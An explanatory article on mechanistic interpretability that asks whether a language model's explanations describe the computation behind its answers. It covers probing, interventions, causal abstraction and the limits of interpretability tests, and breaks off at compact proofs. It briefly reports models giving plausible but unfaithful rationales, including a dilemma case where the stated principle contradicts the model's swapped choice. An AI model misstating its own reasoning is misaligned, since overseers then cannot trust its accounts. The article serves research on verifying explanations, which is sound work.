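# Mechanistic interpretability and whether a language model can show how it reached an answer

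## How a language model produces an answer and an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that studies how the internal computations of neural networks produce their behaviour. Researchers record the numbers a network computes while processing an input, change some of them, and observe how the output changes. Groups in computer vision and language processing did this kind of work separately for years before the name became common. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the field's history back to studies from the 1980s of how small networks represent concepts. Much of the work now concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

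A language model can always supply a reason for its answer. If it answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and is then asked why, it will write a sensible paragraph about Dallas being in Texas. Its training does not guarantee that this paragraph describes the computation that produced "Austin". The central question is whether examining that computation can yield a true account of how the model reached its answer, and whether a person could rely on that account.

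### From a prompt to the next word

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write a longer reply, software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, followed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" through Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, which gives "Austin" a probability of 92 percent. The model begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of 2,560 numbers. Then 34 layers revise these vectors in turn. A layer does not replace a vector; it adds to it:

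vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is the running total at each token position. It can be pictured as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer, where the list of numbers in each cell is an activation. Because every layer only adds to the total, the vector at the top of a column is the original vector plus everything the layers added, and researchers can ask how much each part contributed.

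Attention moves information between columns. Each layer contains several attention heads. To update a position, a head computes a "query" vector for it, compares that with a "key" vector from each position it can read, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then adds the weighted sum of those positions' "value" vectors to the stream. A head can read only the current and earlier positions, so nothing in the "Dallas" column depends on the "is" that follows.

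A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block works inside a single column. Its first matrix compares the vector with many learned patterns, a nonlinear function suppresses the weak matches, and its second matrix adds a learned vector to the stream for each match that remains. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised example with the words "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", the first matrix responds to the pair, and the second adds "plays basketball", a fact that is stored in the model's weights and does not appear in the prompt.

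In the Dallas prompt, the intermediate step, "Texas", is visible on the grid. Zahedi and colleagues read the cells with a Jacobian lens. This tool estimates which words an activation promotes, using the average effect that small changes at its layer have on the final output. In the "Dallas" column, "Texas" ranks among the top words from layer 6. In the column of the last token, "is", "Texas" appears at layer 23 and "Austin" at layer 26. After layer 34, the model converts the last column's vector into probabilities, and "Austin" gets the highest.

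*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) found a similar division of labour in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", early MLP blocks add facts about the company to the representation at the last token of "Beats Music". Information about the relation "is owned by" reaches the last position in the prompt, where attention heads extract the matching fact, "Apple". The paper reports this kind of extraction in about 70 percent of predictions. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) places factual recall in early MLP blocks for most GPT-family models, but in early attention for most models of the Qwen family.

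### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

Reading an activation one number at a time usually doesn't work. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, the pattern-matching units between an MLP block's two matrices. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so no sensible label could cover everything it responded to.

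The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so each feature gets a direction across many neurons instead of its own neuron. A feature here is a direction in activation space that stands for one recognisable thing, such as "Texas". The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Beckmann compares features to sliders that the layers push up or down. A space of 2,560 dimensions can hold only 2,560 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. The interference between these directions is tolerable as long as few are active at once.

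Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis. Neurons can also acquire mixed meanings without it. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the model predicts that input's token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss (the penalty that training reduces) of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two inputs, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the average loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two inputs, even though it is harder to interpret.

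A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that searches for feature directions. It rewrites an activation *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

where each *d* is a learned direction, each *f* is the strength of that feature (zero or more), and *b* is a constant offset. Training penalises the squared difference between *x* and the rebuilt version, and it also penalises the sum of the strengths, which drives most of them to zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues trained such networks on 8 billion activations from their 512-neuron layer, with lists of between 512 and 131,072 features, and looked most closely at a list of 4,096. Labels come afterwards: a person or another program examines the passages in which a feature is most active and names what they have in common.

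This training does not depend on what the model later does with the activation, so a clear label does not prove that a feature plays a part in the computation. Barez and colleagues report that many extracted features may be non-causal or illusory. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some deep sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description, but they leaned towards the first view because they found similar features in different models.

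### Present in the model, or used by it

Probing is the standard way to look for information in activations. A researcher records activations for many inputs, labels each input with some property, such as the state a city lies in, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activation. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but later layers may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can encode linguistic properties even when their task does not require them.

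To test whether a model uses the information in an activation, a researcher has to change the activation, let the remaining layers run, and observe the output. Ablation removes part of the computation, patching replaces an activation with one from another run, and steering adds a direction to an activation. Geva and colleagues used a form of ablation that blocked the last position from attending to the subject of the sentence. Doing this in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent.

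The Dallas prompt shows why the extra step matters. "Texas" can be read in two columns, at "Dallas" and at "is", the last column. Zahedi and colleagues removed the "Texas" direction at "Dallas" in layer 21 and added the one for "California", and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, with a probability of 89 percent. Across 40 such pairs of US cities, this edit produced the new state's capital 92 percent of the time, while random edits never did. The same swap in the last column succeeded in at most 8 percent of pairs. On the Dallas prompt, it made the model output "California" instead of a capital.

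Patching in the whole activation from the city's column in a run about Oakland changed the answer up to layer 24 but had no effect from layer 25, by which point attention had carried the needed information to the last column. A map of readable words would show "Texas" twice, but only the "Texas" in the city's column is a step on the way to "Austin".

Readings can also suggest a shortcut that the edits do not support. For cities outside the United States, the capital was readable at least as early as the country in 77 percent of items, which looks like a memorised link directly from city to capital. But swapping the country at the city's position redirected the answer in 98 percent of pairs, which is hard to reconcile with a link that bypasses the country.

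Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same mismatch in a vision model that counts objects. In its final layers, a probe could read the total from the positions of the objects with more than 90 percent accuracy, but patching those positions left the model's count unchanged. In the middle layers, where the probe did much worse, patching flipped the count.

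In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a truthfulness probe for the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into sparse-autoencoder features and ablated features in groups. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many features were ablated. Ablating features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and ablating random features flipped 1 percent.

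Even if removing a piece of information doesn't change a network's behaviour, the network may have been using it. Barez and colleagues point out that a network may hold redundant copies of the same information.

### Three sources of an explanation

Someone who wants to know why a model gave an answer can read what it wrote before answering, ask it to explain afterwards, or have someone analyse its activations.

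The reasoning a model writes before its answer is its chain of thought. Each written token becomes input for the next, so this text can, but need not, help produce the answer. Zahedi and colleagues had Gemma-3-4B-it answer 400 questions step by step. For the 258 it got right, they searched for the final answer in the columns of the prompt, which cannot depend on reasoning that comes later. When a question needed one fact, the answer was already the top readable word somewhere in those columns in about nine cases out of ten. The share was about 40 percent when a question needed two facts in sequence, and 5 to 7 percent for puzzles about putting objects in order, no higher than for a wrong answer. They did not edit these early answers, so the written steps may still have mattered even when the answer was present before the model wrote them.

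A model writes a post hoc explanation when someone asks it to explain an answer it has already given. This takes a new computation, in which the model processes the question, the answer and the request for a reason, and predicts what comes next. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, observes that nothing guarantees that this second computation uses the representation that drove the decision. With "Austin" already in the text, the model can write a plausible explanation from general knowledge about Texas.

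Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, go further and say that language models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs. This is too strong as a statement about the architecture. Within one conversation, the columns over the question keep the values they had when the model produced "Austin", because they cannot depend on later tokens, and attention heads can still read them. But there is no guarantee that the heads do read them, or that the information they retrieve appears in the explanation. The wording of the explanation doesn't settle this either, because, as Eftekharizadeh notes, if an explanation omits a real cause, the computation that produced it may never have used that cause, or may have used it without naming it.

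An outside analysis of the activations, like the one that found "Texas" in the "Dallas" column, does not depend on what the model writes about itself. One such analysis, the attribution graph, maps the features active on a single prompt and estimates their effects on one another and on the answer. This work is slow and expensive, and Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can identify a real causal path but miss others that contribute to the same answer.

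### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing. It is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the answer and how those causes combined. When an answer is wrong, a faithful explanation can reveal the bad reason behind it, but a plausible one can make the answer look right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing the two, because where faithfulness has legal consequences, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

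Language models are good at producing plausible explanations because developers train them to give coherent and helpful responses, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, and a convincing rationale is one such response. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) concludes that models should be credited with generating such rationales but not with explaining their decisions.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) includes a clear example of a model failing to give its actual reason for an answer. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a vehicle kills four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, so the principle, though plausible,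 cannot have decided the first case.

Their overall finding is more favourable. They tested 18 models by asking other models to predict each one's answers to slightly altered questions, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The predictors made 11 to 37 percent fewer errors with the explanations, which helped more than explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer. Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled every predictor. The test only measures behaviour, though, and an explanation can improve predictions by stating a rule that the model's answers happen to follow, even if the model computes those answers in a different way.

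## What makes an explanation true of the computation

People can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but not whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* points out that anyone able to judge faithfulness this way would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with the correct reasons for an answer doesn't help either, because an explanation can score well by describing what the model should have done, even if the model did something else.

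An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. The paper describes an imaginary system that highlights input words as the supposed reasons for an answer. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users who find the content words more convincing will trust the model when it is right, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

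Other tests look at predictions, but two models can make the same predictions while reasoning differently. For example, one program can compute *a* + *b* + *c* by adding *a* and *b* first, and another by adding *b* and *c* first, and their outputs will always match. Telling them apart requires looking at the intermediate values, and preferably changing one. The paper points out that some of these tests nevertheless assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

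### Four requirements

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the faithfulness of chains of thought into four requirements, which also make sense for other explanations.

Causal relevance means that each stated step affects the model's answer. A step fails this test if someone can replace it with its negation and the model still gives the same answer.

Causal dependence means that the stated steps, and not something else, produced the answer. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, and the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model correctly works out that the third side is 13 cm, but then copies 32 cm from the prompt without saying so, which makes the number look like the result of a geometrical argument.

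An explanation is complete if it includes every critical cause of the answer. A model may recall part of a solution from memory while also using the derivation it writes down. If the derivation leaves out the recall, it is incomplete but not false.

Soundness, which fits poorly with the other three requirements, means that the reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as those of logic or law. The paper first says that soundness is not strictly necessary, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but then calls all four requirements jointly necessary. The first statement is better, because soundness is desirable in a model's reasoning but an accurate description of that reasoning doesn't require it. If a model reached its answer through a fallacy, a faithful explanation has to report the fallacy, and correcting it would make the explanation less faithful.

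An explanation can be complete without listing every operation. The paper requires an idealised causal model that includes the important causes and gets their relations right. "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" omits nearly everything the network did, but it can still be faithful if something in the network corresponds to "Texas" and changing it changes the answer as the explanation implies. Causal abstraction formalises this condition.

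### Causal abstraction and the interchange test

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. A neural network and a simple algorithm are both causal models. The network's variables are its activations, and the algorithm's are a few meaningful quantities, such as "the state the city is in". An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and recomputes everything that depends on it.

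Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the basic condition like this, where *N* is the network, *A* is the algorithm and *i* is an intervention on the network:

τ(Run(*N* with *i*)) = Run(*A* with ω(*i*))

Here τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's states, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result with τ must give the same outcome as translating the intervention with ω and running the algorithm with that intervention.

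This equation alone does not determine where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that two models can agree exactly under interventions and still leave this open. The stricter notion of constructive abstraction therefore adds an alignment, which assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of network variables and a rule for reading its value from that group. Some network variables may belong to no group.

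Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a hand-built network that receives two pairs of objects and computes whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Its first hidden layer contains one unit that computes max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and another that computes max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). The two units have equal values exactly when *x*₁ = *x*₂, so comparing them gives the algorithm's variable "the first pair matches". The next layer has four units with no counterpart in the algorithm, but the abstraction is still exact, so an explanation can be true of the computation even if it leaves out a whole layer.

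Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, showed how to test an alignment with interchange interventions, a form of patching in which the algorithm predicts the result. The experimenter runs the network on a "source" input and records the activation at some location *L*. The network then processes a "base" input, but with the recorded activation transplanted into *L*. The experimenter does the same with the matching variable *S* of the algorithm. The account passes if, for every base and every source,

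*N*(base, with *L* from source) = *A*(base, with *S* from source)

Their example is a network that adds three digits, *a* + *b* + *c*. Suppose two researchers disagree about what the network stores at *L*. One thinks it stores *a* + *b* and adds *c* later. The other thinks it stores *b* + *c* and adds *a* later. On the input (1, 2, 3), both expect 6. An interchange with (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 7) as the source separates them:

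| What *L* stores | Value from the source | Added from the base | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 4 + 5 = 9 | *c* = 3 | 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 5 + 7 = 12 | *a* = 1 | 13 |

If the network outputs 12, the second researcher is wrong, and if it outputs 13, the first researcher is wrong. An output of 6 would suggest that *L* plays no part in the sum, and an output of 16 would suggest that *L* already holds the source's total.

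With the source (4, 5, 6), which the paper uses, both researchers expect 12, so the test cannot separate their accounts. A perfect score on pairs where the accounts agree is no evidence for either. If primes mark the source's digits, the first account predicts *a*′ + *b*′ + *c* and the second predicts *a* + *b*′ + *c*′. These predictions differ only when *a*′ − *a* ≠ *c*′ − *c*.

Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs. A computer can check every pair for a small network. For a language model, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the share on which the model's output matches the algorithm's. This share is called the interchange intervention accuracy, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses it to measure how closely an algorithm abstracts a network.

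Passing this test is a stronger result than a successful probe, and networks can fail it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues tested two language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined "every", "some", "no" and "not" in complicated ways, and the researchers had an algorithm that computes the right label step by step. BERT, an early transformer, reached 88 percent accuracy, and interchanges showed that it partly followed the algorithm's structure. An LSTM, an older type of network, reached 46 percent and showed no such structure.

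Those experiments transplanted whole activation vectors. Since features are often directions, the experimenter may need to transplant only the part of the activation that lies along one direction. Distributed alignment search, from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), trains a map that re-expresses an activation in new coordinates. The experimenter swaps some of those coordinates, and the inverse map converts the result back. Training adjusts the map until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The original method used rotations as the maps. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, researchers could not find the matching-pairs algorithm in any set of neurons in a trained network, but found it after rotating the activations.

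Researchers can use the trained map to find variables they would otherwise miss, but the map is also part of the test and has been optimised to pass it.

### One network, many accounts

Even without a trained map, passing the test does not establish what the network does. Suppose that the adding network has not added anything yet at the layer in question, and holds *a*, *b* and *c* in three separate places. Transplanting the first two places from the source gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the first researcher predicted. Transplanting the last two gives 1 + 5 + 7 = 13, as the second predicted. Each account passes on all million pairs if the location is chosen to suit it, although the network has computed neither partial sum. Only a finer intervention reveals this, such as transplanting just the place that holds *a*, which gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

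*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tests GPT-2 small, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10, by comparing each layer with five accounts of what the network has computed so far. In one account, the numbers are still separate. In three others, the network has summed a different pair, and in the last it has summed all three numbers.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations of a single network can pass testing. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, such as "*A* or *B*, but not both" and "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*". They asked which of these combinations the network uses, and where.

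They first listed the parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and every consistent way of labelling the neurons in each part as logic gates. They found 85 of these parts, or circuits, with an average of about 536 valid labellings each. Then they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that passed the interchange test perfectly. They found 159 successful alignments, including some for each algorithm.

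A network can be labelled in several ways because a neuron's activation doesn't come with a cutoff between off and on. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. With a cutoff between 0 and 1 the neuron computes "or", and with a cutoff between 1 and 2 it computes "and". Either label is valid if the labels on later neurons are consistent with it.

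These totals include trivial variations as well as real disagreements, because two circuits count as different even if one just has an extra connection. The more serious finding is that two different algorithms both aligned perfectly with the same network. XOR is also easy to explain in several ways, since it has only four input combinations on which a wrong explanation could fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, they found fewer explanations per network, although the decline levelled off after four gates.

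The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. In a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so we don't know how far the problem extends there. But Méloux and colleagues reasonably argue that anyone who thinks it disappears in larger models should show why.

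### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the trained map in distributed alignment search can be any invertible function and not only a rotation. They proved that a perfect map then always exists, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
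- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it.
- The network is large enough, and has its layers in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why the result holds. Because every input leaves a distinct trace, a flexible enough map can in effect identify the input and compute the algorithm's variables itself. Because every output has some activation that produces it, the map can then turn a transplanted value into an activation that yields the required answer. The map therefore ends up carrying out the algorithm, which Sutter and colleagues call a form of extreme overfitting.

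The paper's summary, that any network can be mapped to any algorithm, is broader than its theorem. The theorem's fifth assumption limits it to networks that solve the task, and the algorithm has to solve the same task. The claim about untrained networks comes from experiments, not from the theorem.

In those experiments, the researchers had Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the person giving is the first or the second one named. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task. Yet with a flexible map, the algorithm reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on models of every size while their weights were still random. The largest model began to learn the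 task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training.

A second test used a small network on the matching-pairs problem. With linear maps, accuracy fell in the third layer, which researchers would normally take to mean that the variables are no longer there in usable form. With flexible maps, accuracy did not fall, so that conclusion depended on the kind of map. Flexible maps exceeded 80 percent accuracy even on a small network with random weights.

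A map that exists in theory may still be hard to find. Every type of map stayed near 50 percent for one algorithm, which copies the first object and computes the answer from there. Sutter and colleagues think their flexible maps were too small for this algorithm.

An untrained network has no procedure for working out who received the mango. If an account can still score 100 percent on that network with an unrestricted map, a high score with such a map is not evidence of what a trained network does.

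### Allowing only linear maps

The natural repair is to allow only simple maps. The theorem does not cover linear maps, and in the Pythia experiments their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task, as it should in a good test, and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify the intuition. They also report that linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so a linear map may also learn some of the task itself.

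The restriction also assumes that networks store quantities linearly. In 2025 Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that was stored nonlinearly. But they describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that use "onion" representations, in which a vector's direction records which symbol appeared and its order of magnitude records the symbol's position. A search limited to linear maps can miss such a variable.

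Linear maps can also find variables that the model does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a deliberately absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, so "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". The model they used, Pythia-1b, does not follow this rule, but they were able to train a map under which transplanting the value for a feminine subject pushed the model towards plural verbs. The map consisted of a rotation plus a linear adjustment of only two coordinates.

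The map had combined two unrelated directions. One separates activations for masculine and feminine subjects, and moving along the other shifts the model from singular to plural verbs. When the experimenter swaps the value along a diagonal between the two, the difference in gender determines how far the activation moves, and part of that movement is along the direction that controls the verb. The paper calls the result a parasite feature. It proves that suitable linear maps exist whenever a network has two such directions and the activations are separated enough, with a similar proof for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

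The same thing happened with a hypothesis that, unlike the gender rule, was reasonable. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. The hypothesis, which came from an interpretability benchmark, was that language models use a "carry" variable too. If they do, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations could not find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map did, and swapping the variable's value had the predicted effect.

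The researchers then removed the two coordinates that the map had found. The model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at about 99.1. The two coordinates could control the answer, but the model added almost as well without them. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because networks sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model may also have a real carry variable stored non-linearly.

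Plotting the activations was a second check. Pythia does follow the rule that singular subjects take singular verbs, and for that rule, each input's activations lay in the region that produces that input's output. For the two parasite features, the inputs' activations lay together in a neutral zone, and the direction that separated them was at right angles to the direction that changed the output.

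### Testing on new inputs

Researchers can also require an account to hold for inputs unlike those used to find it. This works well against maps that memorise. The flexible maps for the mango task scored 100 percent on new sentences, but their accuracy was low when the sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A map that had located the model's own record of who was giving and who was receiving should work with any names.

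Geiger, Harding and Icard base their answer to the theorem on this point. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers, because some map gives an experimenter perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades ago, arguing that loose definitions of computation make it trivial to say that a physical system implements one. Geiger and his co-authors argue that an account that holds only in this minimal sense may explain very little. In their view, researchers see a small sample of a model's behaviour, and an account is a good explanation if it helps them predict what the model will do elsewhere, including after further training.

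A researcher might conclude that a model decides whether a price lies within a range by comparing it with the lower and upper limits. If this is correct, the explanation should still hold when the price is in Turkish lira instead of dollars. In some experiments, variables located with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on inputs changed in this way.

Parasite features are harder to catch with new inputs, because a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects will probably separate new ones too. The absurd rule about verbs could therefore survive a test on unfamiliar nouns. Removing the coordinates exposed the carry variable, which a test on new inputs might not have done. Researchers also have no agreed rule for how new the inputs must be. They have to decide which changes, such as a different name or currency, should make no difference, and that decision already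 relies on a view of how the model works.

### Accepting more than one account

Researchers may not need to choose between some of the rival accounts. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model can use any account that lets them do so.

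This reply works for the adding network that keeps its three digits separate. "It combines *a* and *b*, then *c*" and "it combines *b* and *c*, then *a*" are both acceptable summaries of a more detailed account, which explains why both pass. The only mistake would be to conclude from either summary that the network has already computed a partial sum.

Differences in purpose or level of detail cannot reconcile accounts of the same location that predict different results, such as 12 and 13 in the original example. One of those accounts is wrong at any level of description. Such differences also don't explain the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues compared accounts with the same purpose and level of detail. A person who asks why the network answered 1 gets a different reason depending on whether a neuron computes "and" or "or".

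Méloux and colleagues consider several ways to choose among competing accounts. Preferring the simplest did not single one out in their networks. Applying causal abstraction more strictly might rule out more of them. Interchange tests usually examine only the parts of the network that an account mentions, but the full theory also requires a causal reason for leaving out the rest. Meeting that demand would test completeness, one of the four requirements, and would take much more work than swapping one activation. They also recommend checking an account with several kinds of evidence, as the removal of the carry coordinates did.

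Even a well-tested account will usually have exceptions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues that an explanation simplifies the model and therefore must go wrong on some inputs, so researchers should measure how faithful it is instead of requiring it to be perfect. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a case where the less accurate account may be the better one. A network follows the matching-pairs algorithm except that it treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. Strictly, it implements a more complicated algorithm that includes this exception. The simple algorithm misdescribes this one case, but it lets a researcher explain the wrong answer as an error in which the network mistook the two objects for a match.

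Interchange accuracy is an average, so an explanation that scores 95 percent may still be wrong about the one answer a person is asking about. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests measuring faithfulness for groups of similar inputs, or even for single inputs, so that someone could rely on an explanation in those cases even if the method that produced it sometimes fails on others.

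## Small and sparse models whose workings can be written out

For a few very small networks, researchers have written down almost the entire computation and checked it on every possible input. The best-known case is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). They trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, except that here the count restarts at 113 instead of 12, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to add nearly all the other pairs correctly too.

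### Addition on a circle

The network turns each number into points on several circles. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113, so adding one to the number moves the point *k*/113 of the way round. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the attention and MLP layers do with two trigonometric identities:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

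sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

The output layer combines these waves to give every candidate answer *c* a score:

score(*c*) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos *w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)

where each αₖ is a fixed weight. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. A single wave would not be enough, though. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 has gone almost exactly once round the circle and scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they had equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

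Nanda and colleagues worked this out from the weights and activations, then tested it. The formula accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70 percent, which suggests that the rest was noise. When they replaced 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, the loss rose by 3 percent and accuracy did not change.

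The account also explained why the network's accuracy on new pairs jumped only after about 10,000 passes through the data, when it had already memorised its training examples. The researchers tracked how well the five frequencies alone could do the task and found that the addition mechanism had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400. The jump came later, as the network lost its memorised answers.

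### Another algorithm for the same sums

Similar networks can do modular addition in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer added angles as above, a method they call the Clock algorithm. When they fixed the attention to weight both inputs equally, the network learned an algorithm they call the Pizza.

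A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points, which lies inside the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. Its score for each frequency is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet, and the network can't tell the lines apart.

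The score of the right answer should depend on the difference between the inputs in a Pizza network, but not in a Clock network. When the researchers isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 percent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for 75 percent. Other networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and some used neither algorithm.

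*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Each frequency narrows the answer to evenly spaced candidates (about 8 apart for frequency 14), and combining the frequencies leaves only one. This description can be true of both networks, but it is too general to explain why one of them has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

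Even these accounts had a gap. They described what went into the MLP block and what came out, but not how its neurons turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found the answer for Pizza networks. The block needs to double the angle of the midpoint, and the neurons do this by approximating an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

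Here φ runs once round the circle, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. Yip and colleagues also found that the networks use extra circles, with double the frequency, to handle numbers on opposite sides. Zhong and colleagues had noticed such circles but thought they contributed little to the answers. Researchers took almost two years to get from the first account of these networks to one that covered the MLP block.

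### Turning an explanation into a proof

A compact proof uses an explanation of how a model works to guarantee a minimum accuracy over all inputs, whereas most tests of an explanation report an average over a sample. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues developed the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 one-layer transformers without MLP blocks. Each model has to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

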